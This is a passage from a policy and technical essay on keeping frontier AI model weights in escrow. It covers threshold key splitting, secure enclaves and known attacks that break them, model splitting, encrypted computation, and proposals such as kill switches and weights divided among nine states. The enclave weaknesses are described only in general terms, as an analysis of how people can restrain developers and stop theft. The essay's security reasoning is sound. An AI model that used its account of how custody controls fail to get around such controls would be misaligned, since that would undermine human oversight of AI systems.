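*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known technical criticism of the idea. Its eleven authors were cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Bellovin. The police wanted to read encrypted messages of almost every kind, anywhere in the world, within two hours and without the owner's knowledge. The paper examines what any system that provided this would involve.

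A key escrow system would need a collection of secret keys that was both very sensitive and constantly in use. Thieves would target it, and its operators could abuse it for money, for ideology or under blackmail. Splitting the keys would reduce these risks but at least double the cost of the agents, and each complete key would still be exposed once somebody reassembled it. The two-hour limit would make mistakes more likely, because in that time an agent would have to verify the identity of an officer from any of more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, check the legal documents, find the right key and send it securely. A thief with an officer's digital signature could forge requests for many keys.

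Abelson and his co-authors also rejected the argument that businesses needed the same system for their own use. A company might want a spare key to its stored files, but it could keep one locally and let a manager who knew the staff decide who should have it. It had almost no use for a spare key to a past telephone call. Above all, it had no reason to hide the recovery of a key from the key's owner, the person most likely to notice if something was wrong.

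Much of this does not apply to model weights. A custodian would serve a few developers rather than thousands of police forces. The developer would normally make the request itself, so the request would not need to be secret. The concerns about insiders and concentrated targets do apply, and are probably more serious for weights. Somebody who stole Clipper keys would still have had to tap a telephone line, but a thief who took usable weights from a custodian would need only computers to run them. Key custody is safer in this respect because the thief would also have to get the encrypted weights from the developer.

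### What a trustee for weights would need

An independent trustee for model weights would need funding. A software escrow agent can charge the customer, but an escrow that protects the public has no obvious customer. If the developer paid and could stop paying, the trustee would depend on the company it might have to refuse. An endowment or a fee fixed by law would be safer. NIST estimated that the Clipper escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, even though the escrow agents only had to store and release short keys. A trustee with exclusive custody of weights would also have to run the models. If it borrowed the developer's engineers for this, it might be in the AEC's position at Site Baker, where a handful of AEC staff supervised several hundred people from another organization.

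The trustee would also need a legal duty to someone who could enforce it. A software supplier and its customer can each enforce the contract against the escrow agent, whereas Clipper's users had no such claim on NIST or the Treasury. If only the developer could sue the trustee, the trustee would have much more reason to be careful about refusing access than about granting it. Damages would be of limited use in any case, because they would not recover leaked weights.

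The trustee would need technical skill as much as good intentions. It would have to confirm that it had received the real model in its latest version, much as NCC compiles deposited code, and then keep it secure against capable thieves. The NSA had some of the best cryptographers in the world, and Blaze still found a flaw in its design about a year after the announcement. A small charity should expect to make mistakes too, and would need outsiders to look for them.

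Protection from the state is the hardest condition to meet. Froomkin points out that the government can subpoena a spare key from whoever keeps it, possibly without the owner ever knowing. The same would apply to a private trustee holding model weights. Escrow could therefore make it easier for a government to get the weights secretly, particularly if the trustee also needed an official licence or security clearances. Trustees in different countries could each hold part of a key to the weights, so that no single government could compel enough of them to hand over their parts. This would be slower and more expensive, and it would work only if the developer could not hand over a usable copy itself.

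### Suggestions for a neutral custodian

Several published suggestions resemble a neutral custodian, but none is a detailed plan for a trust or non-profit to hold frontier weights.

The blog post *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* proposes escrow as a way to check developers' safety claims. The developer would publish a fingerprint of each model it deployed and record the model's safety tests inside secure hardware. It would then place an identical copy in escrow and could keep using its own. The escrowed copy would be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk, and anyone could then verify that the tests had used the real model. The proposal does not name a custodian.

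In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Proof of Retention* argues that nobody can check this promise. It proposes published proofs of retention, which leave the only copy with the developer rather than an outside custodian.

*Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, from the non-profit OpenMined, focuses more on who approves each use. It describes a company loading its model into a secure enclave, where other people vote on what the model may do. This shares authority over the model's use without giving the weights to a trustee. The model is still closed in practice if only two organisations have a vote, but it will feel open if any two people in a country can approve a request, because almost nothing will be refused.

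Some trusts already have power over AI developers without holding their weights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects some of the company's directors. Through them, the trustees can influence company policy on everything, including matters a custodian of weights would never see, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. But the weights stay on servers the company controls, so if an executive misused a model in secret, the trustees would have to find out, persuade the directors to act, and rely on employees to carry out the board's orders. A trustee that held the only usable weights, or the key to them, could refuse the executive's request when it arrived, provided the developer had no way to run the model without asking.

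## How a laboratory could run weights it cannot copy

A custodian's refusal of a request is effective only if the developer has no other way to run the model. The developer must therefore be unable to read the weights, even though its staff use the model all day. Engineers can arrange this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they slow the model down and whom everybody has to trust.

### Splitting the key

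Protecting the key to the encrypted weights is the easiest part. If a single custodian holds it, a corrupt official could release it or a fire could destroy it. The Clipper chip's designers split each key between two agencies, which made theft harder, but losing either half meant losing the key. A threshold scheme avoids this problem by splitting the key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *t* learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

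Suppose three trustees want to share the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. They work modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, in this case 5, and uses the line

*y* = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

The secret is the value of *y* when *x* is 0. Each trustee gets the value at a different point:

- The first, at *x* = 1, gets 7 + 5 = 12.
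- The second, at *x* = 2, gets 7 + 10 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 0.
- The third, at *x* = 3, gets 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5.

If the second trustee is away, the other two still have the points (1, 12) and (3, 5). From the first point to the second, *y* changes by 5 − 12 = −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Since *x* increases by 2, the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Going back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 12 − 5 = 7, the secret.

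Without another trustee's share, the first trustee knows only that the line passes through (1, 12). For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a line through that point, and because the slope was chosen at random, all 17 secrets are equally likely. A real scheme uses a prime number far too large for anyone to guess the secret, and a more complicated curve instead of a line if more than two holders must agree.

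The scheme costs almost nothing to run. Choosing the trustees and how many of them must agree is harder, particularly if they are states. If two of three must agree, any two can release the weights over the third's objection, and blocking a release takes two refusals.

But a threshold scheme protects the weights only while they are stored. Once the trustees combine their shares on an ordinary computer, the developer can save a decrypted copy, just as it could if a single custodian released the key. Before sending their shares, the trustees need to know what the receiving machine will do with the key.

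### A machine its operator cannot read

A secure enclave is meant to give them that assurance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops.

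Trask and his co-authors use enclaves to let two organisations send confidential data to the same machine. A custodian could use the same procedure to send a key:

1. The developer starts an enclave and loads the software that will run the model. The weights are still encrypted.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
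3. The custodian sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created. This report is the attestation.
4. The custodian checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It uses the random number to confirm that the report is new, and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.
5. If everything matches, the custodian encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can read it, and it decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

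An attestation identifies the software but cannot show that it is safe. A program that copied the weights to an outside disk would still get a valid attestation. So the custodian has to read the source code, make sure it has no remote login or other way to get the weights out, and rebuild it to confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation. The custodian has to do this again whenever the developer changes the software. Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes can change the terms of the escrow by approving different software, whatever the contract says.

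The custodian can refuse the key each time the enclave restarts. To end access before the next restart, it would need either control of the machine or approved software that stops unless the custodian keeps renewing its permission. In the procedure that Trask and his co-authors describe, the only special power of the party that launches the enclave is to switch it off, so the custodian lacks that power if the developer launches it.

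Enclaves now reduce speed only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With protection on, answering requests was about 1–3% slower and training was 10–13% slower. Badly configured software lost 30–40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably wants enclaves to look practical, but they say that Nvidia reports similar results for answering requests. They measured only speed and assumed that the enclaves were secure.

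Companies already sell services of this kind. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs language models in enclaves on its Azure cloud and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. These systems are meant to hide the weights from the cloud company and customers' prompts from the model's provider, whereas a custodian would need to hide the weights from the developer.

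### How enclaves have failed

An enclave still requires trust. Trask and his co-authors write that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat it by colluding, so a user has to trust them not to. The lowest layers of software are also secret, and only the manufacturer can vouch for them. In an escrow, a few chip companies would therefore share the custodian's responsibility without being parties to the agreement.

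Outsiders have also broken enclaves. In autumn 2025 researchers published several attacks, the last of which defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations and then run AI workloads without protection. A custodian could check a compromised machine's attestation, find nothing wrong and send it the key that decrypts the weights, even though the developer could read the machine's memory.

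These attacks require physical access to the server. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Physical access is an even greater concern for weight escrow than for cloud computing. A cloud customer can hope that Amazon or Google won't want to take its servers apart, but under key custody, the organisation that has the machines is the one the custodian is trying to restrain. That organisation also controls the operating system, which the newest attack requires in addition to physical access.

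Attackers do not always need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, cites a 2026 paper on extracting the root secret from one model of AMD's server chips with software alone. The paper's title begins "Insecure Despite Proven Updated", which suggests that rejecting out-of-date chips may not be enough to keep a custodian safe.

Manufacturers can repair some of these faults, and a custodian can refuse to send keys to chips with known faults. But weights need more reliable protection than most data in an enclave, because a breach lasting an hour might expose an hour of customers' conversations but could give the developer a permanent copy of the model. A sensible precaution is for the custodian to post its own guards around the machines, which brings the arrangement much closer to exclusive custody. American planners accepted a similar limit on their nuclear locks,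 which could deter troops from using a weapon but were not guaranteed to defeat an organised group with time to work on it.

### The British trial and its successor

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried using an enclave to test a model. Anthropic wanted to keep its weights from the institute, and the institute wanted to keep its test questions from Anthropic, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them.

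*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how each organisation kept its secret on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test program, and both organisations read and approved it. Their servers then sent the real model and questions over encrypted channels to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that used an Nvidia H100 chip. The enclave ran the program, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

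GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's questions. The partners did not try to hide the test program from Anthropic or the model's architecture from the researcher.

With everyone on a call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and sending back the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the test's running time only as "under two hours", which is consistent with OpenMined's figure.

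They judged that scaling up to the largest models would take significant engineering but that the foundational research problems had been solved. The team that ran the trial was a little less confident. A large model has to run on many chips at once, and the timing of the messages between them might reveal proprietary information about the model. The team thought this needed research. The team also wanted software to schedule work across clusters of enclaves, a way to hide the model's architecture, and a much shorter approval process.

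In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both the model and the test data were private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its weights. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the milestone that the 2024 trial, which used a public model and public data, had not reached.

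The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small enough to run on one H100. Trask, Messing and their co-authors also admit to some compromises. The evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, since each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

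A custodian should not accept an enclave if the developer owns the cloud, writes code that nobody else has read and vouches for the attestation, because the custodian would then mostly be relying on the developer's word. Google also had its own weights in readable form throughout. Both trials tested ways to hide a model from outsiders, and nobody has tested whether an enclave can hide a frontier model from the company that made it.

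### Encrypting weights as a model trains

In both trials, the model's weights existed before they reached the enclave. Under a proposal called model locking, special chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so the developer would never have a readable file.

Model locking will not be ready for some time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* took most of its mechanisms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It says that some of the mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need modified hardware.

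Training a model inside today's enclaves would come fairly close. The chips would keep the weights encrypted in memory and on the links between chips, and the training program would save intermediate versions of the model only in encrypted form. The best available estimate of the slowdown is the 10–13% that Asad and Grunseid measured, all of it from encrypting traffic between the chips. Their largest training job was a model with about 43 billion weights on a single machine, whereas a frontier model needs many machines. They did not measure traffic between machines but expect it to be harder to protect.

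Other hardware locks are closer to ordinary copy protection. *LLA* (2025) describes a way to alter some of a finished model's weights so that it works properly only on a chip with the right key and gives much worse answers with the wrong one. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes tying a model to one device or to a family of devices. Both would help a company that sells copies of its model, but they would not restrain the company itself, because it had the unlocked weights to begin with.

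A manufacturer can even build the weights into the chip itself. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas makes chips that each run one model at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. A custodian could count and guard such chips as physical objects, much as the AEC guarded its capsules. But nobody can retrain weights that are part of a circuit, and whoever designs the chip needs the complete weight file.

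### Splitting the model

The parties could split the weights themselves instead of the key. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues asked whether two parties could train a model together so that each had to consent to every use of it. Most of them worked at DeepMind, and one, Trask, later worked on both enclave trials.

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. In their example, Alice holds the weights of the first layer and Bob holds the rest. A training step goes like this:

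1. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers.
2. Bob runs those numbers through his layers and measures how far the output is from the correct answer.
3. Bob works backwards through his layers to find how each weight should change, and sends Alice the numbers she needs to do the same.
4. Alice adjusts her layer.

To use the finished model, they only need to run the input forwards. Either can stop the model by refusing to take part. The calculations are the ordinary ones, so the main extra work is sending numbers back and forth. A custodian in Alice's place would need computers fast enough to keep up with every request the developer made.

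The weak point is that Bob might be able to rebuild Alice's layer. Martic and his co-authors measured how hard this is with a ratio:

hardness = (cost of retraining to the original performance) ÷ (cost of the original training)

The numerator is the average amount of training needed with the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 1 would mean that Bob needs as much training as if he started again, and a hardness near 0 would mean that Alice's share protects almost nothing. The researchers trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, then erased one part of each and retrained it. Recovering full performance took about 40% of the original training for both networks. Recovering most of the performance often took much less, especially for ResNet50. Agents that played video games were harder to repair, because an agent with a missing layer played too badly to produce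 useful experience to learn from.

The number of weights in the missing part made little difference, so a custodian could not make itself much safer by holding a bigger share. The 40% is an upper limit, because untested methods may be faster. Martic and his co-authors assumed an attacker with all the training data and everything else except the missing weights, which is a fair description of an AI developer. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and 40% of that is about $31 million. It is unknown whether the ratio holds for language models. If it does, splitting would deter a casual thief much better than a large company. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still lists shared governance of models as unsolved, along with tamper-proof hardware and the prevention of model theft.

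### Computing on encrypted weights

Two older techniques could keep the weights hidden even if the developer read a machine's memory. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer could run the model with encrypted weights, and the custodian, which would have the only key, would decrypt each answer. In multiparty computation, several parties hold random-looking shares of the weights and calculate together, so no single party ever has the real weights.

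Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation are slow. In 2018 Martic and his co-authors put the overhead for each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation, and they ruled out both for training large networks.

Researchers have since made encrypted computing much faster. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that an H100 took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. An older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

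These times cover only reading the prompt. Writing a reply under encryption is even slower, because the model has to run again for every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544 seconds per token on an H100 with the whole process encrypted. The model was the smallest version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

More importantly for escrow, most of this work is meant to protect a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, not to protect the weights. Fan and her co-authors state that their server holds the weights in readable form and that they do not try to protect them. Encrypting the weights as well would make the calculation slower because, as *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains, multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more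 computation than simpler operations. A developer willing to show its prompts could leave them unencrypted, but this would help only in the first layer, because that layer's output depends on encrypted weights and so is encrypted too. *FAME* (2025), a hardware design for cases where both inputs are encrypted, speeds up matrix multiplication, one of the building blocks of a language model.

Multiparty computation can also hide the weights, but it is slow. PUMA, the first such system that researchers tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). At that rate, a 600-token answer would take 50 hours. PUMA's security also assumes that all three parties follow the protocol. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that even on a single laptop, with no messages between computers, a common software library for multiparty computation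 ran models roughly 50 to 200 times slower than normal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares figures like these with a slowdown of under 7% for enclaves. Of these techniques, only enclaves both hide the weights in use and run frontier models at a practical speed, despite their record of failures.

### What developers need to do each day

An enclave would probably be enough for answering customers' questions, which can pass through a narrow interface. Training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals all require more access to the weights.

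Training and fine-tuning produce new weights, which the custodian also has to protect. An enclave can do this work if the program saves its results only in encrypted form. But engineers constantly revise their training programs, and the custodian has to check each revision before it releases a key. In the British trial, two organisations needed nearly half an hour to agree on one simple test of one small model. A laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments a week could not work like that. Instead, the custodian would have to approve a general set of tools in advance and let researchers combine them freely.

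A method from the Google trial might let a custodian allow new experiments without reading the code for each one. Under this method, a party can keep parts of its code secret as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluators could not apply the method fully to Google's own model because it used too much proprietary code.

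Research into a model's internals is the hardest task to allow safely. Researchers record the numbers that pass between layers, change them and see what the model does. Outside evaluators sometimes need this access too. But a researcher who can export any internal number can eventually export the weights. The custodian would have to limit how much information leaves the enclave, which would block some legitimate research. Nvidia's enclaves also disable the usual tools for timing and profiling programs, because those tools could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to find other ways to time their programs, and engineers trying to speed up a model would have the same problem.

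| Design | Answering requests | Training and fine-tuning | Studying internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold scheme alone | Normal speed once the holders release the key, but the developer can then copy the weights | Same | Same |
| Secure enclave | About 1–3% slower | 10–13% slower on one machine; not measured on many | Only with approved tools and limited output |
| Model locking | On authorised chips | On authorised chips, which may need new hardware | Inside the secured environment |
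| Weights built into a chip | Very fast | Impossible | Limited to what the chip was built to reveal |
| Split model | Custodian takes part in every request | Custodian takes part in every step | Developer can read only its own layers |
| Encrypted computing | Minutes per token, even for small models | Far too slow | Only what the key holders agree to decrypt |

### The copy the developer kept

All of these designs face the same objection. The developer makes the weights, so if it trains a model on its own computers in the ordinary way, it can save a copy before the custodian receives anything. The custodian can verify that it has the real model, but not that it has the only copy. The AEC did not have this problem with the armed forces, because it made the capsules itself and an Air Force base could not duplicate one.

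One reply is to train the model inside the custodian's facility. The developer would send in its code and data, the custodian's staff would control the machines and everything that left the building, and the finished weights would never exist anywhere else. This is the most convincing answer because it does not depend on a chip that can prevent its owner from extracting the data it holds. It is also the most expensive, since the custodian would need one of the largest data centres in the world and its own staff to run it.

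The other reply is to encrypt the weights from the start. The training program would create the first random weights inside an enclave or a locked chip, and they would stay encrypted from then on. The developer could keep its own data centre, and the custodian would need only the key and the right to inspect. But the protection would have to work throughout training and for as long as the model mattered, against a developer with physical access to the machines. One successful attack would be enough to produce a copy, and the custodian might never find out.

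Neither reply covers existing models, because their developers have had the weights in readable form. Neither would stop a developer from training a second model elsewhere with the same code and data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats locks as one part of a larger system that would also track chips and regulate their sale, and it argues that the system needs every part to work. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also wants chips to attest to what they are running, and lists the chips already in use as a difficulty. A developer with a hidden copy of the weights could run it on those chips.

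Even so, a hidden copy may be less useful than the official one. Someone could ask a secret model a few thousand questions using a modest number of chips, and would be very hard to catch. But running millions of copies at once, as in Forethought's scenarios, takes large data centres, electricity and staff, which inspectors could look for. A custodian who could not rule out a hidden copy might still be able to prevent its large-scale use, but only with the authority to inspect the developer's computers as well as hold its key.

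## Proposals for governments to hold the weights

Governments are the obvious choice if the custodian has to look for hidden copies of the weights, because unlike a private trustee, they can search a developer's data centres, post guards there and punish anyone who hides a copy. But few proposals focus on government custody. Most are plans for a national or international project to build advanced AI, with at most a few lines on who would hold the weights. The most specific proposal would divide the weights among nine states.

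### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes this plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He presents the plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to continue this line of research. He is sure that many of the details are wrong, but includes them so that a plan will exist if political opinion suddenly shifts.

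MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat divided power. Under the first agreements, in 1964, the US had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. For some of those decisions, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The US had agreed from the start to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%.

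MacAskill suggests nine founding members for an AGI project. Five already share intelligence with one another (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be in proportion to ownership, except that companies would have none.

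The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would get a share of the profits and cheap, restricted access to the models. Countries that broke it would lose all trade in AI.

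Three provisions deal with physical control:

- Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries.
- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to them.
- If it proved technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founder, and only two-thirds of the founders together could decrypt them.

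MacAskill included the switches and the divided weights in case the US took full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he mentions Shamir's threshold scheme as one way to divide the weights.

### Six founders out of nine

Opening the weights would require the agreement of six of the nine founders, or two-thirds, so the US would need five others. Even with all four of its intelligence partners, it would need at least one of the four chip countries. Any four of the other founders could block the US, so the chip countries could do it by themselves, as could the intelligence partners.

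The US could not block the others in the same way, because any six of its eight partners could decrypt the weights without it. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the US.

In formal votes, the US would have 52% of the votes and could carry most decisions alone, because these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US could block any major decision, since everyone else together has only 48%. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, just enough if all of them agreed.

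| Action | What it requires | Could the US do it alone? | Could the US prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | Yes | Yes |
| Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | No | Yes |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | No | No |
| Shutting down a data centre | Apparently any founder | Yes | No |

Six founders might therefore be able to decrypt the weights even if the US had lawfully voted against releasing them. MacAskill does not suggest a different way of dividing the key, but one could make the American part necessary. This would match the voting rules and might be easier for the US to accept.

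MacAskill also appends a draft treaty that is weaker than his proposal. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but not the separate agreement of the founders, and it leaves out the kill switches and the divided weights. It also does not specify what happens to the votes on shares that companies buy. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody cast those votes, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions by itself, including treaty amendments that change the terms of custody. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since he wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions.

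### When the model has to run

MacAskill includes the condition "if technically feasible" but leaves several technical questions open. A threshold scheme protects weights only in storage, and the project would be running its models all day in several countries. He does not explain whether six founders would have to approve each use, each new data centre or only the first decryption. He also does not specify whether each founder would hold part of the weights or part of a key. With Shamir's scheme, every part is as long as the secret, so dividing the weights would mean sending each country a file of several terabytes, while dividing a key would mean sending only a short number.

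The kill switches could make up for some of this. If American troops entered a data centre while a model was running, the readable weights would be in the chips' memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If a founder used the switch in time, the troops would be left with an encrypted file that they would need five other governments to open. But this works only if nobody, including the companies that trained the model, has already saved a readable copy. MacAskill asks for very strong security but does not specify the methods.

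He doubts that the US would accept the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder alternative to him, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy its own if others broke the agreement. This would reduce what a disloyal member could do with the model, but that member could still run it on its own chips.

The US would also have to want to join. MacAskill expects the country to value its partners' money, researchers and chip factories. The partners could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to build a rival project. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. He has also become less sure that such a project is desirable. He now gives more weight to the possibility that automated AI research will speed up progress less than he had thought,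 and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

Other international plans cover custody in less detail. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Whoever ran it would therefore hold the only weights for such systems.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized AI powers build frontier models without the US or China. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these options. The main concern is that a foreign supplier could cut off these countries' access to AI, so they would hold the weights to guarantee that access. Escrow has a different aim, which is to restrain the user, and publishing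 the weights would make that permanently impossible.

### A single American project

A purely national project would not need a treaty. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make the project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should take control.

Her design centres on a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The technical staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe at four points: before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using it internally, and before giving it access to new systems. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority. An internal audit team would check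 that people followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, and the President could order a halt unilaterally.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares the board to existing nuclear bodies. The President appoints up to five members to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but her board's decisions would be binding, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for reactors.

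She wants the project to protect its weights heavily, but does not give custody of them to anyone separate from the people who run the models. The board would have the same access to data centres as contractors on the site. It could refuse permission to use a model, but the staff would still have the files. She also limits the board to technical safety as far as possible, so others would decide, for instance, how the government used an approved model against its rivals.

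She proposes that a planning division, perhaps within the Defense Department, prepare for an attempted coup by people in the project. The response might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. She otherwise leaves the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her report, though she wants others to take it seriously. This is a large omission for escrow, because her safeguards would work best against a reckless research team and less well against a President who appointed the board and commanded the soldiers who were supposed to intervene.

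In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) give that danger more attention. They run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. After interviewing more than 100 specialists over a year, they concluded that the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, would probably have to oversee a national project. Most of the specialists doubted that the government could run one well from day to day, so Harris and Harris recommend a partnership in which private laboratories build the AI while the government supervises security, control and the chain of command.

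They warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. To prevent this, they want an arrangement modeled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons in place before anyone needs it. They also want whistleblower protections so that overseers can hear directly from researchers. If an AI became persuasive enough, nobody on the project would be allowed to question it alone. They leave the project's designers to decide how many people should sign off on a major decision, which decisions count as major, and which "codes and keys" should control the system.

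A model can perform an enormous variety of actions, whereas a code on a bomb has to block only one. Harris and Harris recognise this and ask how anyone would check the instructions people give to the most dangerous models. A custodian that held only the key to the weights could decide whether the model ran but not what people asked it to do.

Some of the security measures in the two American plans conflict with MacAskill's plan. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which she notes would rule out a remote shutdown device. Leaders in nine capitals would then have to rely on someone at the site to switch anything off. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between data centres in different American states would be too vulnerable for one large project, even over dedicated cables. Links between continents would presumably be more vulnerable.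 MacAskill could avoid this by training each model at a single site, but the host country would then have all the weights when they are most exposed.

### Protection from foreign spies

Arguments for government custody often start with the risk of theft. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND's study of weight security found that companies might need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights. The highest of the study's five security levels is for defending against attackers with the resources of the most capable states. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, such an attacker can have more than 1,000 people and spend years on an operation. It might recruit the company's employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and measure a building's electrical emissions while its hackers attack the network.

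Harris and Harris go further than RAND, writing that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. Their evidence for this comes mostly from anonymous sources, and they censored parts of their report, so outsiders cannot judge how widespread such thefts are. But they also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft.

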